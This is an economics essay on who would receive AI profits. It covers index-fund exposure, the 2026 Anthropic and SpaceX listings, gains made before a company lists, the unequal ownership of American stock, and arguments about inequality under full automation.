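**AI developers** would profit most if one or two of them stayed well ahead and customers found it hard to switch. Their revenue is already large, but Prospect reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit because they spend so much on computers and energy. Anthropic reported a profit for the second quarter of 2026, but many industry observers doubted it.

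An index fund would hold some of these winners. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta develop AI and are in the main indexes, while OpenAI is still private. Anthropic is now listed, but S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided in June to keep its rule that a company must trade for 12 months after its initial public offering before joining the S&P 500. Funds that follow this index can't buy Anthropic before November 2027, although indexes with other rules may add it sooner. Major indexes also weight each company by the value of only the shares that public investors can trade. Anthropic's offering covered about 5% of the company, so index funds may at first hold much less of it than its total value would suggest.

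**Chip and data-centre owners** would earn the most if computing power stayed scarce while developers competed with each other. In Growiec and colleagues' model, hardware owners are the main winners in the long run if AI can do every essential task. But high profits attract new suppliers, and some of the present demand depends on money moving between the same companies. Prospect describes Nvidia investing $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to spend it on Nvidia's chips.

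Index funds hold many of these companies, but which ones depends on the fund. MSCI World, a widely used index, covers 23 developed countries and leaves out Taiwan and South Korea. A saver whose fund tracks it owns shares in Nvidia but not in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, or in the South Korean companies that make much of the world's computer memory.

**Companies that adopt AI** could keep the gains if they combine it with something their rivals lack, such as private data or a well-known brand. The superstar mechanism seems most relevant here. If every bank cuts its costs by 20% with the same AI model, competition will probably pass most of the saving on to customers. If only the largest bank has the data to use the model well, it can lower its prices a little, gain customers and keep the rest of the saving as profit. A broad index fund suits this outcome best,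 because the winners could be in any industry. It would still miss private companies, including new ones that use AI to take business from those in the index.

**Consumers** would gain most if developers, chipmakers and adopters all faced strong competition. In that case a would be small, and shares would be a poor way to benefit from AI. An index fund might even lose value while the economy grew, if investors had paid for profits that companies never earned. People would gain from lower prices in proportion to what they spend, so someone who has lost their wage and has no other income would gain little.

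These outcomes can overlap, and the balance between them may change. For example, chipmakers could earn the most profit while computing power is scarce, and companies that adopt AI could earn the most later.

### How much of an index fund is in AI companies today

Index funds already have a lot of money in companies linked to AI. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) counted 41 such companies that made up 48.68% of the S&P 500's value in October 2026. The list includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, so a narrower definition would give a lower figure.

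The five largest companies make up a large part of both the S&P 500 and MSCI World. The S&P 500 weights below come from US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026), and the MSCI World weights come from MSCI (2026).

| Company | S&P 500, May 7, 2026 | MSCI World, October 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.78% | 5.25% |
| Alphabet | 7.19% | 3.28% |
| Apple | 6.41% | 5.65% |
| Microsoft | 4.59% | 4.11% |
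| Amazon | 4.36% | 2.60% |
| Total | 30.33% | 20.89% |

Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft together rose from 18.8% of the S&P 500 in May to more than 21% in early October, according to Prior (2026). The weights are only slightly lower in a broader world index. In MSCI's index of 8,036 stocks, which includes emerging markets, Nvidia was 4.58% and Apple 4.26% at the end of September.

Someone with $10,000 in an MSCI World fund at the end of October therefore had about $2,100 in these five companies. Only part of that was a stake in AI, since Apple's value depends mainly on phones and Amazon's partly on retail. The rest of the fund also includes companies that could profit from AI or lose business because of it.

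Today's S&P 500 weights are a poor guide to which companies will earn the profits from AI in the long run. In June 1965, AT&T made up 9.11% of the index and General Motors 7.06%. The ten largest companies at the time all later fell to much smaller weights, and three entered bankruptcy proceedings, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants* (2026). A fund tracking the index would have bought the companies that replaced them only after those companies joined the index.

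## Gains made before a company is listed

The more a company has grown before it lists its shares, the more an index fund loses from this delay. Amazon listed in 1997, three years after its founding, valued at less than $500 million, so anyone with a brokerage account could share in almost all of its growth. Anthropic listed five years after its founding, valued at about $1.5 trillion.

When a company lists, the fraction of AI profit earned for holders of listed shares (b) rises. But the earlier owners keep the increase in the company's value up to that day, and later buyers pay for it in the share price. That price doesn't affect b, which measures only who receives the profit.

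By one estimate, private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If AI profits followed the same pattern, b, the share going to listed companies, would be about 0.8. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all private until June 2026, so b was probably much lower for AI developers.

### Why companies stay private longer

Companies list their shares to raise money and to let founders, staff and early investors sell. They can now do much of this without a stock exchange. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in a single round in May 2026, not far short of what SpaceX raised from the public a few weeks later. Large private companies also arrange for staff to sell shares to outside investors. American law now lets a company have more shareholders before it must publish accounts much as a listed company does. In 2012 Congress raised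 the limit from 500 to 2,000 and stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay.

An AI developer's most valuable assets are intangible, such as trained models, research methods and the knowledge of its staff, so outsiders find them harder to value than a railway's track and engines, which investors could inspect. Explaining these assets in public would also reveal them to competitors, but the company can show them to a few large investors who promise secrecy. Those investors can then buy early with better information than the public has.

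Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus, which can reveal a lot about its business. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that the company had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

The cost of AI, however, pushes developers to go public. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years. Few groups of private investors could supply that much. While a software company with modest costs can stay private indefinitely, a company training the largest models may eventually need to raise money from the public.

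### Who can invest in private companies

American rules mostly limit direct investment in private companies to "accredited investors", who qualify through income, professional knowledge or a net worth of at least $1 million, excluding their main home. But these rules may not be the main barrier. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026), in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, point out that the $1 million threshold doesn't rise with inflation. It roughly marked the top 1% in 1979, and many more people have passed it since. Yet the richest 1% of Americans have held more than half of all private-business equity in every survey since 1989, including 65% in 2022. The poorest 90% held 6% that year, much of it probably in their own small businesses.

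Someone with $1 million can legally invest in a promising AI start-up, but they still have to hear about it, persuade the founders to accept their money and meet the minimum investment. Founders who can choose their investors tend to prefer well-connected funds that can invest again later. Relaxing the legal limits on who can invest would therefore do little by itself to spread ownership.

### Private innovation and the wealth of the top 1%

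The economists Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist tried to measure how much this unequal access has contributed to wealth inequality. They first needed to know how much value private companies create, which is difficult because these companies have no share price.

For listed companies, the researchers used an existing method that infers a patent's value from how the company's share price moves when the patent office grants the patent. They then estimated how these values depend on six characteristics of the patent, including how often later patents cite it and how many claims it contains. They applied the same relationship to private companies' patents to estimate the value of each one, then subtracted research spending.

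By this measure, private companies' share of the value of American corporate innovation rose from 16.5% in 1979 to 38.9% in 2015. Their share of the number of patents stayed around 30%, so the increase came from higher estimated value per patent and lower research spending.

The researchers then built a model in which everyone can invest in listed companies but only the top 1% can invest in innovative private ones. The extra return that the top 1% earn each year is

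extra return = (1 − t) × p × v / s

Here t is the tax rate on capital gains, p is the private share of innovation value, v is the value of all corporate innovation in the year as a fraction of household wealth, and s is the top 1%'s share of that wealth. With rounded values of t = 20%, p = 39%, v = 3% and s = 33%, the extra return is 0.8 × 0.39 × 0.03 / 0.33, or about 2.8 percentage points a year. Dividing by s roughly triples the result, because a gain worth about 1% of all household wealth goes to people who own a third of it.

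The top 1%'s actual share of wealth rose from 23.2% in 1979 to 35.8% in 2015. The model also produces increases in this share under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise in the top 1%'s share of wealth, 1979–2015 |
|---|---|
| Actual rise | 12.6 points |
| Only the top 1% can own private innovation | 8.8 points |
| The same, but the private share stays at 16.5% | 4.1 points |
| The same, but innovation adds no more to wealth each year than in 1979 | 2.7 points |
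| The rest of the top 10% have partial access | 6.4 points |
| Everyone earns the same average return | 1.0 points |

Unequal access explains about 70% of the rise in the main version and about half in the version where more people have access. Growth in private innovation and in innovation as a whole both matter, and they reinforce each other.

The estimated patent values are the weakest part of the evidence. The method assumes that a private company's patent is worth as much as a listed company's patent with the same characteristics. A start-up might gain less from a patent because it can't afford a factory or a long lawsuit, or more because its whole business depends on the patent. The researchers also find that private companies' research spending fell by 2.6% a year after inflation while the estimated value of their patents rose. The companies may have become much more efficient, but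 an error in the estimates would produce the same pattern.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that companies are staying private longer. Private companies' share of innovation value rose from 11.9% in 1985 to 38.3% in 1995, then stayed fairly stable until the data end in 2015. The data therefore don't cover the present AI boom, and patents are a poor measure of innovation by AI developers, which keep much of their work secret.

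The model may also reverse part of the causation. It assumes that wealth gives people access to private companies, but many founders joined the top 1% only because their company succeeded. Some of the value also goes to ordinary people through pension funds that invest in private companies. The study makes a good case that private ownership can concentrate wealth on a large scale, but its 70% figure is probably too high.

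### Evidence from early-stage investing

Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026) found in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* that rich individuals' share of the money raised by early-stage American companies rose from 2% in 2004 to 6% in 2022. By the end of 2022 these investments were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have earned in any major American stock index.

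The researchers used a change in tax law to find out how the extra money affected the companies. Congress had expanded a tax break on gains from shares in small companies, which gave rich people a new reason to invest in qualifying companies. The resulting investments made start-ups 5.6% more likely to stay private. So private money helps to delay listing, as well as responding to companies that list late.

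The researchers then recalculated the wealth of the richest 0.5% as if that group had put this money in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. The group's share of wealth would have grown 26% less from 2010 to 2022. This estimate isn't very stable, as Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2025) had put it at 14% in a July 2025 draft.

Some investors in the study did consistently better than others, which suggests that skill or connections matter even among people with access. Start-up returns are also very skewed. A household newly allowed to buy shares in five start-ups would most likely end up with five poor investments, much as most individual listed stocks have done worse than Treasury bills. A fund that held hundreds of private companies would be safer, but the best companies can choose their investors and might not accept its money.

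### How much of Anthropic's rise came before its listing

Anthropic announced a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. It was worth $965 billion by June, when Rolfes (2026) analysed the company in *Anthropic* for the data firm PitchBook. Its IPO in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

Comparing these valuations directly exaggerates early investors' gains, because selling new shares for cash raises a company's value but makes each existing share a smaller fraction of it, an effect called dilution. In November, Anthropic sold 956 million new shares to the public for about $79 billion and another $26 billion of shares to a group of chip and cloud companies. The new shares made up about 7% of the company. Investors from the May round therefore kept about 93% of their original fraction, and their shares were worth 1.55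 × 0.93 ≈ 1.4 times what they had invested.

The last column of this table shows the same adjustment for each earlier round, using the amounts Anthropic raised ($13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May).

| Round | Valuation | Rise in valuation to the IPO | Estimated gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 24 times | 18 times |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 8.2 times | 6.5 times |
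| February 2026 | $380 billion | 3.9 times | 3.4 times |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |

The true gains are probably a little lower, because the estimate ignores shares that Anthropic gave to its staff. Amazon's investments allow a more exact comparison, because their prices are per share and so already account for dilution. Amazon lent Anthropic money through notes that it could exchange for shares, at about $2.09 each for the 2023 notes and $5.05 each for the 2024 notes, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the offering price of $83, Amazon had made about 40 times its money on the first set of notes and 16 times on the second.

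The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Therefore, 85% of the rise from $5.05 to $97.17 came before the public offering. Investors who received shares in the offering gained 17% that day. Anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 13% by the close.

Anthropic would have to be worth about $29 trillion, or more if it issued new shares, for somebody who bought at the first day's close to make 16 times their money. That is close to a year's output of the American economy. Transformative AI could conceivably justify such a value, but a public investor shouldn't expect to repeat the early investors' returns.

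The early investors also took risks. In 2023 nobody knew that Anthropic would do better than dozens of other AI start-ups, so a fair measure of what the public missed would include the losses on those that failed. Anthropic was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules when it listed, so nearly all of its $1.5 trillion value was an estimate of future profit. The early investors had not received AI profits on anything like that scale. If the expected profits come, they will go to whoever owns the shares at the time.

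### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, stayed private for 24 years. It listed in June 2026 after seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. It initially raised $75 billion, and the total rose to $85.7 billion when the banks running the sale used their option to sell more shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). At the valuation SpaceX sought, the public bought about 5% of the company. SpaceX is a less direct investment in AI than Anthropic because its business also includes rockets and satellite internet.

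Of the three developers, only OpenAI has yet to list. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it now seeks no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes. A private investor who had bought at $1.4 trillion would be down about 11% at the new valuation, so exclusion from private markets can protect people from losses as well as deny them gains.

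### When index funds buy a newly listed company

Index funds buy a new company's shares when it joins the index they track. Index providers used to make most newly listed companies wait a long time to join, partly to see whether the shares traded normally. In 2026 several providers shortened the wait for very large companies. Nasdaq announced a "fast entry" rule in May, and others soon changed their rules, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

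SpaceX joined the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, about a week after listing, and the Nasdaq 100 within a month. Anthropic could join the Russell 1000 after trading on December 11 and the Nasdaq 100 on December 21, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). Its wait is slightly longer than SpaceX's because it listed shortly before both indexes' regular December reviews. The S&P 500 is the main exception to this quick entry because of its 12-month rule.

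Index funds lose much less by waiting a few weeks after a listing to buy shares than by missing the years of growth before it. The wait can still cost them money, because traders know roughly when the funds must buy and can buy first, then sell to them at a higher price.

The size of the purchase matters more than its date. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of Anthropic, which implies that about 13.3 billion shares exist. The 980 million shares in the public offering were 7.4% of these. The $1.5 trillion valuation is based on a larger "fully diluted" total, which also counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to staff with stock options. The offering was only 5.4% of that total.

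Most indexes weight a company by its freely traded shares because funds can't buy shares that nobody will sell. Suppose index funds own 20% of the average company (an invented figure). If an index weighted Anthropic by all its shares, the funds would need about 2.7 billion of them, nearly three times the number sold in its public offering. Their buying would push the price up far, and they still couldn't get enough shares. If the index counted only freely traded shares, the funds would need 196 million.

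The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds could buy 29% of the shares sold in the offering, Business Standard reports. This would be about 284 million shares, or 2% of Anthropic's existing shares. As founders, staff and early investors sell, the number of freely traded shares will grow and the funds will buy more, at whatever the price is by then. Index savers will thus acquire most of their direct stake in Anthropic gradually, from earlier owners.

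### Indirect stakes through listed companies

People who save through index funds already owned part of Anthropic indirectly before it listed, because those funds hold shares in Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had both invested in it. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, each more than the seven founders' combined 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes but give the same right to profits as the shares sold to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

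An index fund holds more of Anthropic indirectly through these stakes than it gets directly from the listing. A fund that owns 1% each of Amazon and Alphabet has an indirect claim on about 0.28% of Anthropic. Buying 1% of Anthropic's freely traded shares adds a direct claim on 0.074%, so the listing increases the fund's total claim by only about a quarter at first.

The indirect stake was also much cheaper. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon and Google invested about $51 billion in Anthropic and had a paper gain of about $260 billion at the offering price. A fund that owned 1% of both companies had a claim on $2.6 billion of this gain, before tax. The $260 billion excludes notes that Amazon has yet to exchange for shares, which would be worth about another $128 billion.

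Microsoft gives index savers a similar claim on OpenAI. It owned about 27% of the company after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, though later fundraising has diluted its stake. Savers therefore had some share in the leading private AI developers, but only because a few large technology companies had invested early. They also held these stakes only as part of much larger businesses, so Amazon's share price could fall with its retail profits even as its stake in Anthropic became more valuable.

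### How far the 2026 listings weaken the exclusion argument

The argument that ordinary investors can't own the leading AI developers has become much weaker since the start of 2026. SpaceX is valued at $1.75 trillion, Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. If future profits are proportional to these valuations, SpaceX and Anthropic will earn 72% of the three companies' profits as listed companies. Including Microsoft's stake in OpenAI raises b, the share of profits that belongs to listed companies, to nearly 0.8 for this group. When all three were private, b came only from listed companies' stakes in them and was probably below 0.3.

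Index savers gain less than this rise in b suggests, because c, the fraction of listed shares they own, falls at the same time. Once Anthropic lists, the founders' shares count as shares in a listed company, but the founders still own them. Index savers' claim on Anthropic's profits grows only as their funds buy shares at the market price. OpenAI's listing would have the same effect, unless the public acquired part of the company in another way, such as through the proposed government stake.

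For AI companies as a whole, b seems likely to be between 0.6 and 0.8. The patent study implies the lower figure for all innovation in 2015, and the higher figure matches the estimates for corporate capital and for the three developers after the 2026 listings. The higher end is more plausible because chipmakers and cloud companies, which may earn much of the profit, are mostly listed already. Private ownership then keeps perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of AI profits from shareholders in listed companies.

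People who first invest when a company lists get none of the gains made before then. Early investors have made many times their money on Anthropic, while a saver whose fund buys it in December gets an ordinary share at a price that already reflects expectations of great success. The same could happen with the next generation of AI companies if they can reach valuations of a trillion dollars before they need to sell shares to the public.

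## Who owns the shares

Holders of listed shares probably receive 60 to 80% of AI profits, but most Americans own few shares or none. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households owned 54% of all household-owned shares in 2023, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%.

That makes 93% for the richest 10%, the same figure Axios' *The rich now own a record share of stocks* reported in January 2024. Two months later the Federal Reserve corrected an error in how it had divided shares and several other assets among households, according to the announcements in its *Distributional Financial Accounts*. In the corrected series, the next 40% of households held about 12% of shares in 2023, twice the figure in Trammell and Patel's split, which seems to predate the correction.

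The Federal Reserve estimates that in the third quarter of 2025, the richest 10% of US households owned 87.3% of all household-owned shares, the next 40% owned 11.6%, and the poorer half owned 1.1%. The richest 1% held $28.3 trillion, or about 50%, and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, or about 37%. Ownership is very unequal even within the top 1%. The richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion, which is nearly a quarter of all household-owned shares and almost twice what the poorer 90% held.

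The Federal Reserve takes the split between groups from a survey it runs every three years and forecasts it for later quarters, so the figures for 2025 are projections from the 2022 survey. The figures also include shares in private corporations. The rich own most of those, so listed shares alone are probably spread a little more evenly.

### What pensions change

The figures above leave out shares that people own through workplace retirement accounts such as the American 401(k). In these defined-contribution plans, the worker and employer pay into an account and the worker eventually gets whatever the investments are worth, so the worker gains from rising AI shares just as the owner of an index fund does. A defined-benefit plan promises a set pension, usually based on salary and years of service. If its investments rise sharply, the employer can pay less into the fund, but the pension usually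 stays the same. So only defined-contribution plans add much to c, the fraction of listed shares that a group owns.

The money in these plans is spread much more evenly than other shareholdings. The Federal Reserve estimates that the poorer half of households owns 5.2% of it, the next 40% owns 39.5%, and the next 9% owns 43.5%. That last share was worth $5.7 trillion in early 2026, which puts the total at about $13 trillion, less than a quarter of the $56 trillion that households hold in shares and funds outside the plans.

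Some of the $13 trillion in retirement accounts is in bonds and cash. Assuming 70% is in shares, counting those shares raises the portion of all household-owned shares held by the poorer 90% from 12.7% to about 17%. The poorer half gains only about half a percentage point of this, and the next 40% gains about 4 points. If all of the $13 trillion were in shares, the poorer 90% would hold about 19%.

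| Households, by wealth | 2023, before the correction | Late 2025 | Late 2025, with retirement accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 11.6% | 15.5% |
| Poorer half | 1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Gini coefficient (minimum) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

### How the Gini coefficient follows from the split

The Gini coefficient in the last row is a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, line the groups up from poorest to richest. For each group, let p be its fraction of the population, L the fraction of all shares owned by that group and everyone poorer, and L′ the fraction owned by everyone poorer. Then

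Gini = 1 − the sum over all groups of p × (L + L′)

With the 2023 split, the terms are

- poorer half: 0.5 × (0.01 + 0) = 0.005
- next 40%: 0.4 × (0.07 + 0.01) = 0.032
- next 9%: 0.09 × (0.46 + 0.07) = 0.048
- richest 1%: 0.01 × (1 + 0.46) = 0.015

They add up to about 0.10, so the Gini coefficient is 0.90. The corrected data give 0.87.

The calculation treats everyone in a group as owning the same amount of stock, which is far from true. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Trammell and Patel write that their 0.9 is not a lower bound, but it is one for the split they use, because evening out holdings within a group while keeping its total fixed can only reduce the Gini coefficient. They were right that the true value is higher. If the Gini coefficient within each group were 0.5, the late 2025 figure would rise from 0.87 to about 0.91. Their claim that stock ownership has a Gini coefficient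 above 0.9 therefore probably holds after the correction, but it is probably not "well over" 0.9.

For comparison, they put the Gini coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general because a middle-class family's main asset is usually its house.

### The falling share of the poorer 90%

More American households own some stock than in the past, mostly through retirement accounts. But the poorer 90%'s fraction of corporate shares and mutual funds fell from around 22% in 2000 to 11%, according to *Unequal Ownership* (Eldar and Van Loo, 2025).

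The size of the fall depends on the starting date and on how households are ranked. Eldar and Van Loo define the bottom 90% by wealth in one place and by income (below $180,000 a year) in another. In the Federal Reserve's series by wealth, the 40% of households just below the top 10% owned about 17% of shares in 2000, 21.2% at the peak in late 2002 and 11.6% in early 2026, a fall of about a third from 2000 and nearly a half from the peak. The peak came just after the dot-com crash, and this group's share also rose during the 2008 financial crisis. The group tends to own more of the market when the market is worth less, so an AI boom could easily push its share down further.

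Eldar and Van Loo focus mainly on market power, meaning a company's ability to raise prices or hold down wages because it has few competitors. Suppose higher prices add $100 billion to profits, and the poorer 90% pay $60 billion of this as customers (both numbers are invented). If they own 22% of the shares, they get $22 billion back and lose $38 billion overall. If they own 11%, they lose $49 billion, so the same price increase now moves more money from most households to the richest tenth.

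Eldar and Van Loo also argue that broader ownership might keep prices down. In standard economic models, a company whose owners are also its customers has no reason to overcharge them. This seems much less likely to work in practice, since somebody with $500 in an index fund has almost no influence on the managers of the companies in it. They acknowledge that managers might not respond, but think broader ownership would still be worthwhile for the income alone.

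### What a $10 trillion rise would give each group

American households' stock portfolios gained $10.31 trillion in 2025, reaching $67.77 trillion, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). If a $10 trillion gain were divided according to the older 2023 split of stock ownership, the poorer half of about 340 million Americans would get $100 billion, or roughly $590 each, and the richest 1% would get $5.4 trillion, or about $1.6 million each. The corrected data change these amounts only a little.

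| Group | People | Gain per person, late 2025 split | Gain per person, with retirement accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 3.4 million | $1,480,000 | $1,320,000 |
| Next 9% | 30.6 million | $121,000 | $124,000 |
| Next 40% | 136 million | $8,500 | $11,400 |
| Poorer half | 170 million | $650 | $1,000 |

These are averages, and they assume that rich and poor households are the same size. They are also one-off gains in wealth. A person who sold $1,000 of shares to pay the rent would have nothing left for the next month, and keeping the shares would bring in perhaps $10 to $20 a year in dividends.

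### The whole chain for the poorer 90%

Rosenthal and Mucciolo found in *Who's Left to Tax?* that foreigners held 34% of publicly traded American shares at the end of 2022, so American owners held about two-thirds. The poorer 90% of households own between 12.7% and 19% of the shares that households hold, depending on how one counts retirement accounts. Multiplying that range by two-thirds gives a c of 0.08 to 0.13 for American companies.

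The other two factors are even less certain. A reasonable range for a, the fraction of AI's gains that becomes profit, is 0.2 to 0.6. The higher values apply if AI replaces most labour. A reasonable range for b, the fraction of that profit earned for holders of listed shares, is 0.6 to 0.8.

| Case | a | b | c | Part of AI's gains | Per person, if AI adds $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
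| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 1% | $31 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 3% | $100 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 6% | $204 |

An equal division of the $1 trillion would give every American about $2,900. The poorer 90% would also benefit from lower prices, and perhaps from higher wages or public spending, but very little would reach them through shares. The main limit is how few shares they own. Even if all of AI's gains became profits at listed companies, they would get at most 13%.

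### Why inequality might keep growing

The chain is based on current ownership. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that ownership would become increasingly concentrated under full automation. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because the accumulation of capital used to correct itself.

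Suppose, using invented percentages, that the owners of capital accumulate 10% more of it. If each machine needs a worker, as a hammer does, the return on each machine might fall by 15%. Total capital income would then fall to 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times its previous level, while wages would rise because firms compete for workers. If machines can work without people, the return might fall by only 2%, and capital income would rise to 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078 times its previous level. Saving by the rich would then increase their income without raising wages enough to compensate everyone else.

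Full automation would first raise inequality by making everyone's income depend on what they own. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, the Gini coefficient of income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, which is the Gini coefficient of wealth. But real estate, usually a modest house, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer 50% of people, and Trammell and Patel expect it to gain little from automation, since such houses don't help build robots. They suggest that the Gini coefficient of income could settle at around 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided large losses. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Their 0.95 is a guess, and seems a bit high given the corrected ownership data.

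It would go on rising if people saved at different rates or earned different returns. When all income comes from capital, a fortune grows each year by roughly

growth = fraction of income saved × rate of return

Suppose one family has ten times the wealth of another. The richer family earns a 10% return on its wealth and saves 80% of that income, so its fortune grows by 8% a year. The poorer one earns 7% and saves 40%, so its fortune grows by 2.8%. After 50 years the richer family has almost 120 times as much. In this example neither family earns wages, which used to let poorer families catch up, or at least start again after a bad investment.

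The rich can earn higher returns partly because they can invest in private companies and spread the cost of good advice over more money. AI advisers might narrow this gap. Differences in patience would remain, and Trammell and Patel expect the heirs of the most patient investors to own nearly everything eventually. They conclude that a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this.

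### Whether labour stays scarce

Many of the replies dispute the premise that capital will fully replace labour. In *Dos Capital*, one of the first, Mowshowitz complains that people in these debates often don't state their key assumptions. The most important assumption is probably how fast capital could accumulate before something else, such as land, energy or human work, became scarce.

Economic Forces' case against unlimited accumulation is stronger if hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, new hardware has to earn 33% a year to be worth building. This is a good reason to doubt that the labour share will reach zero, but it doesn't rule out growing inequality. Even if the total amount of capital stopped growing, patient savers could keep buying a larger share of it from everyone else.

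Some work may also stay human because customers prefer it that way. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is hopeful about the future of content creators like himself, though he admits in *AI and the Human Condition* that this might be wishful thinking. But even if some jobs survive, that would not be enough to preserve labour's share of income. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy can't keep growing without, from supplementary work, which it can. In his model, computers take over all the bottleneck work and people may keep some of the supplementary work, but labour's share of income still tends to zero as computing power grows. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same job.

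Trammell returned to the question in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. He lists six well-known models of automation that all imply a labour share falling towards zero, and compares workers to Italians, who together earn less than the rest of the world because there are far more non-Italians. The comparison holds if machines are like additional people, but not if buyers treat human work as a separate product and spend more on it as they get richer, just as people who can already afford enough food spend more on restaurants.

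The labour share depends on whether spending on human work keeps pace with the economy. If the economy grows a hundredfold while spending on human work grows tenfold, the labour share falls from 60% to 6%, even though the average worker earns ten times as much.

### Whether relative wealth matters amid abundance

A worker in that example is much richer than today, and one could reasonably say that other people's larger gains do no harm. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high under full automation. Their prediction is about relative wealth, so nearly everyone could be better off even if it is correct.

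Relative wealth would still matter for things that can't become abundant. Trammell and Patel suggest that quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. A more serious example is political influence, where one person's larger share leaves less for others. Trammell and Patel worry that the rich could steer policy in their own favour, and that a ruling elite with a robotic army could rule without popular support. But they think democracy could survive, and that redistribution might even become easier, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work.

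The abundance argument also assumes that people have money to spend. If wages fall to the cost of running a computer that does the same job, a person who owns no shares and receives no public support may not have enough to live on, even if goods are cheap.

*The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, includes a thought experiment in which AI makes capital as plentiful as air. Capital would then be free, and its owners would earn nothing. The post uses this example to show that extreme assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions, and does not present it as a forecast. It is hard to see how this could literally happen, because savers would stop paying for new data centres well before the return reached zero. Capital would therefore become free only if it cost nothing to make.

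### Whether competition would erode fortunes

New companies have regularly taken business from old ones, as they did from the largest American companies of 1965. This makes it hard for a family to stay rich by owning one company, but it does much less harm to the wealth of a family that owns a small share of every company, including the new ones.

Competition from new companies spreads wealth mainly when their owners weren't already rich. Trammell and Patel agree that founders who start with little and become billionaires have kept the richest investors of each generation from taking all of the next generation's gains. But they expect this to end once AI can found and run companies, because the AI would belong to somebody, and investors could buy anything a talented person without money had to offer.

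This part of Trammell and Patel's argument seems right if AI can replace founders, but premature until then. The current boom has made many people rich who were not a decade ago. Families also spend their money, divide it among several children or give it away. Trammell and Patel expect better legal trusts to prevent some of this, which is quite speculative.

### How factor shares and ownership combine

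Growiec and colleagues provide a way to separate the effect of AI on income from the effect of who owns what. They divide income among three factors: physical capital (K), human thinking (H) and AI software (AI). Leaving out taxes, the inequality of incomes in a country is

V = π_K² × V_K + π_H² × V_H + π_AI² × V_AI + overlap

Each π is the fraction of national income that goes to a factor. Each V on the right is the variance of people's income from that factor relative to the average, which measures how unequally that income is spread. The overlap terms are positive when the people with high wages also have a lot of capital, which is usually the case.

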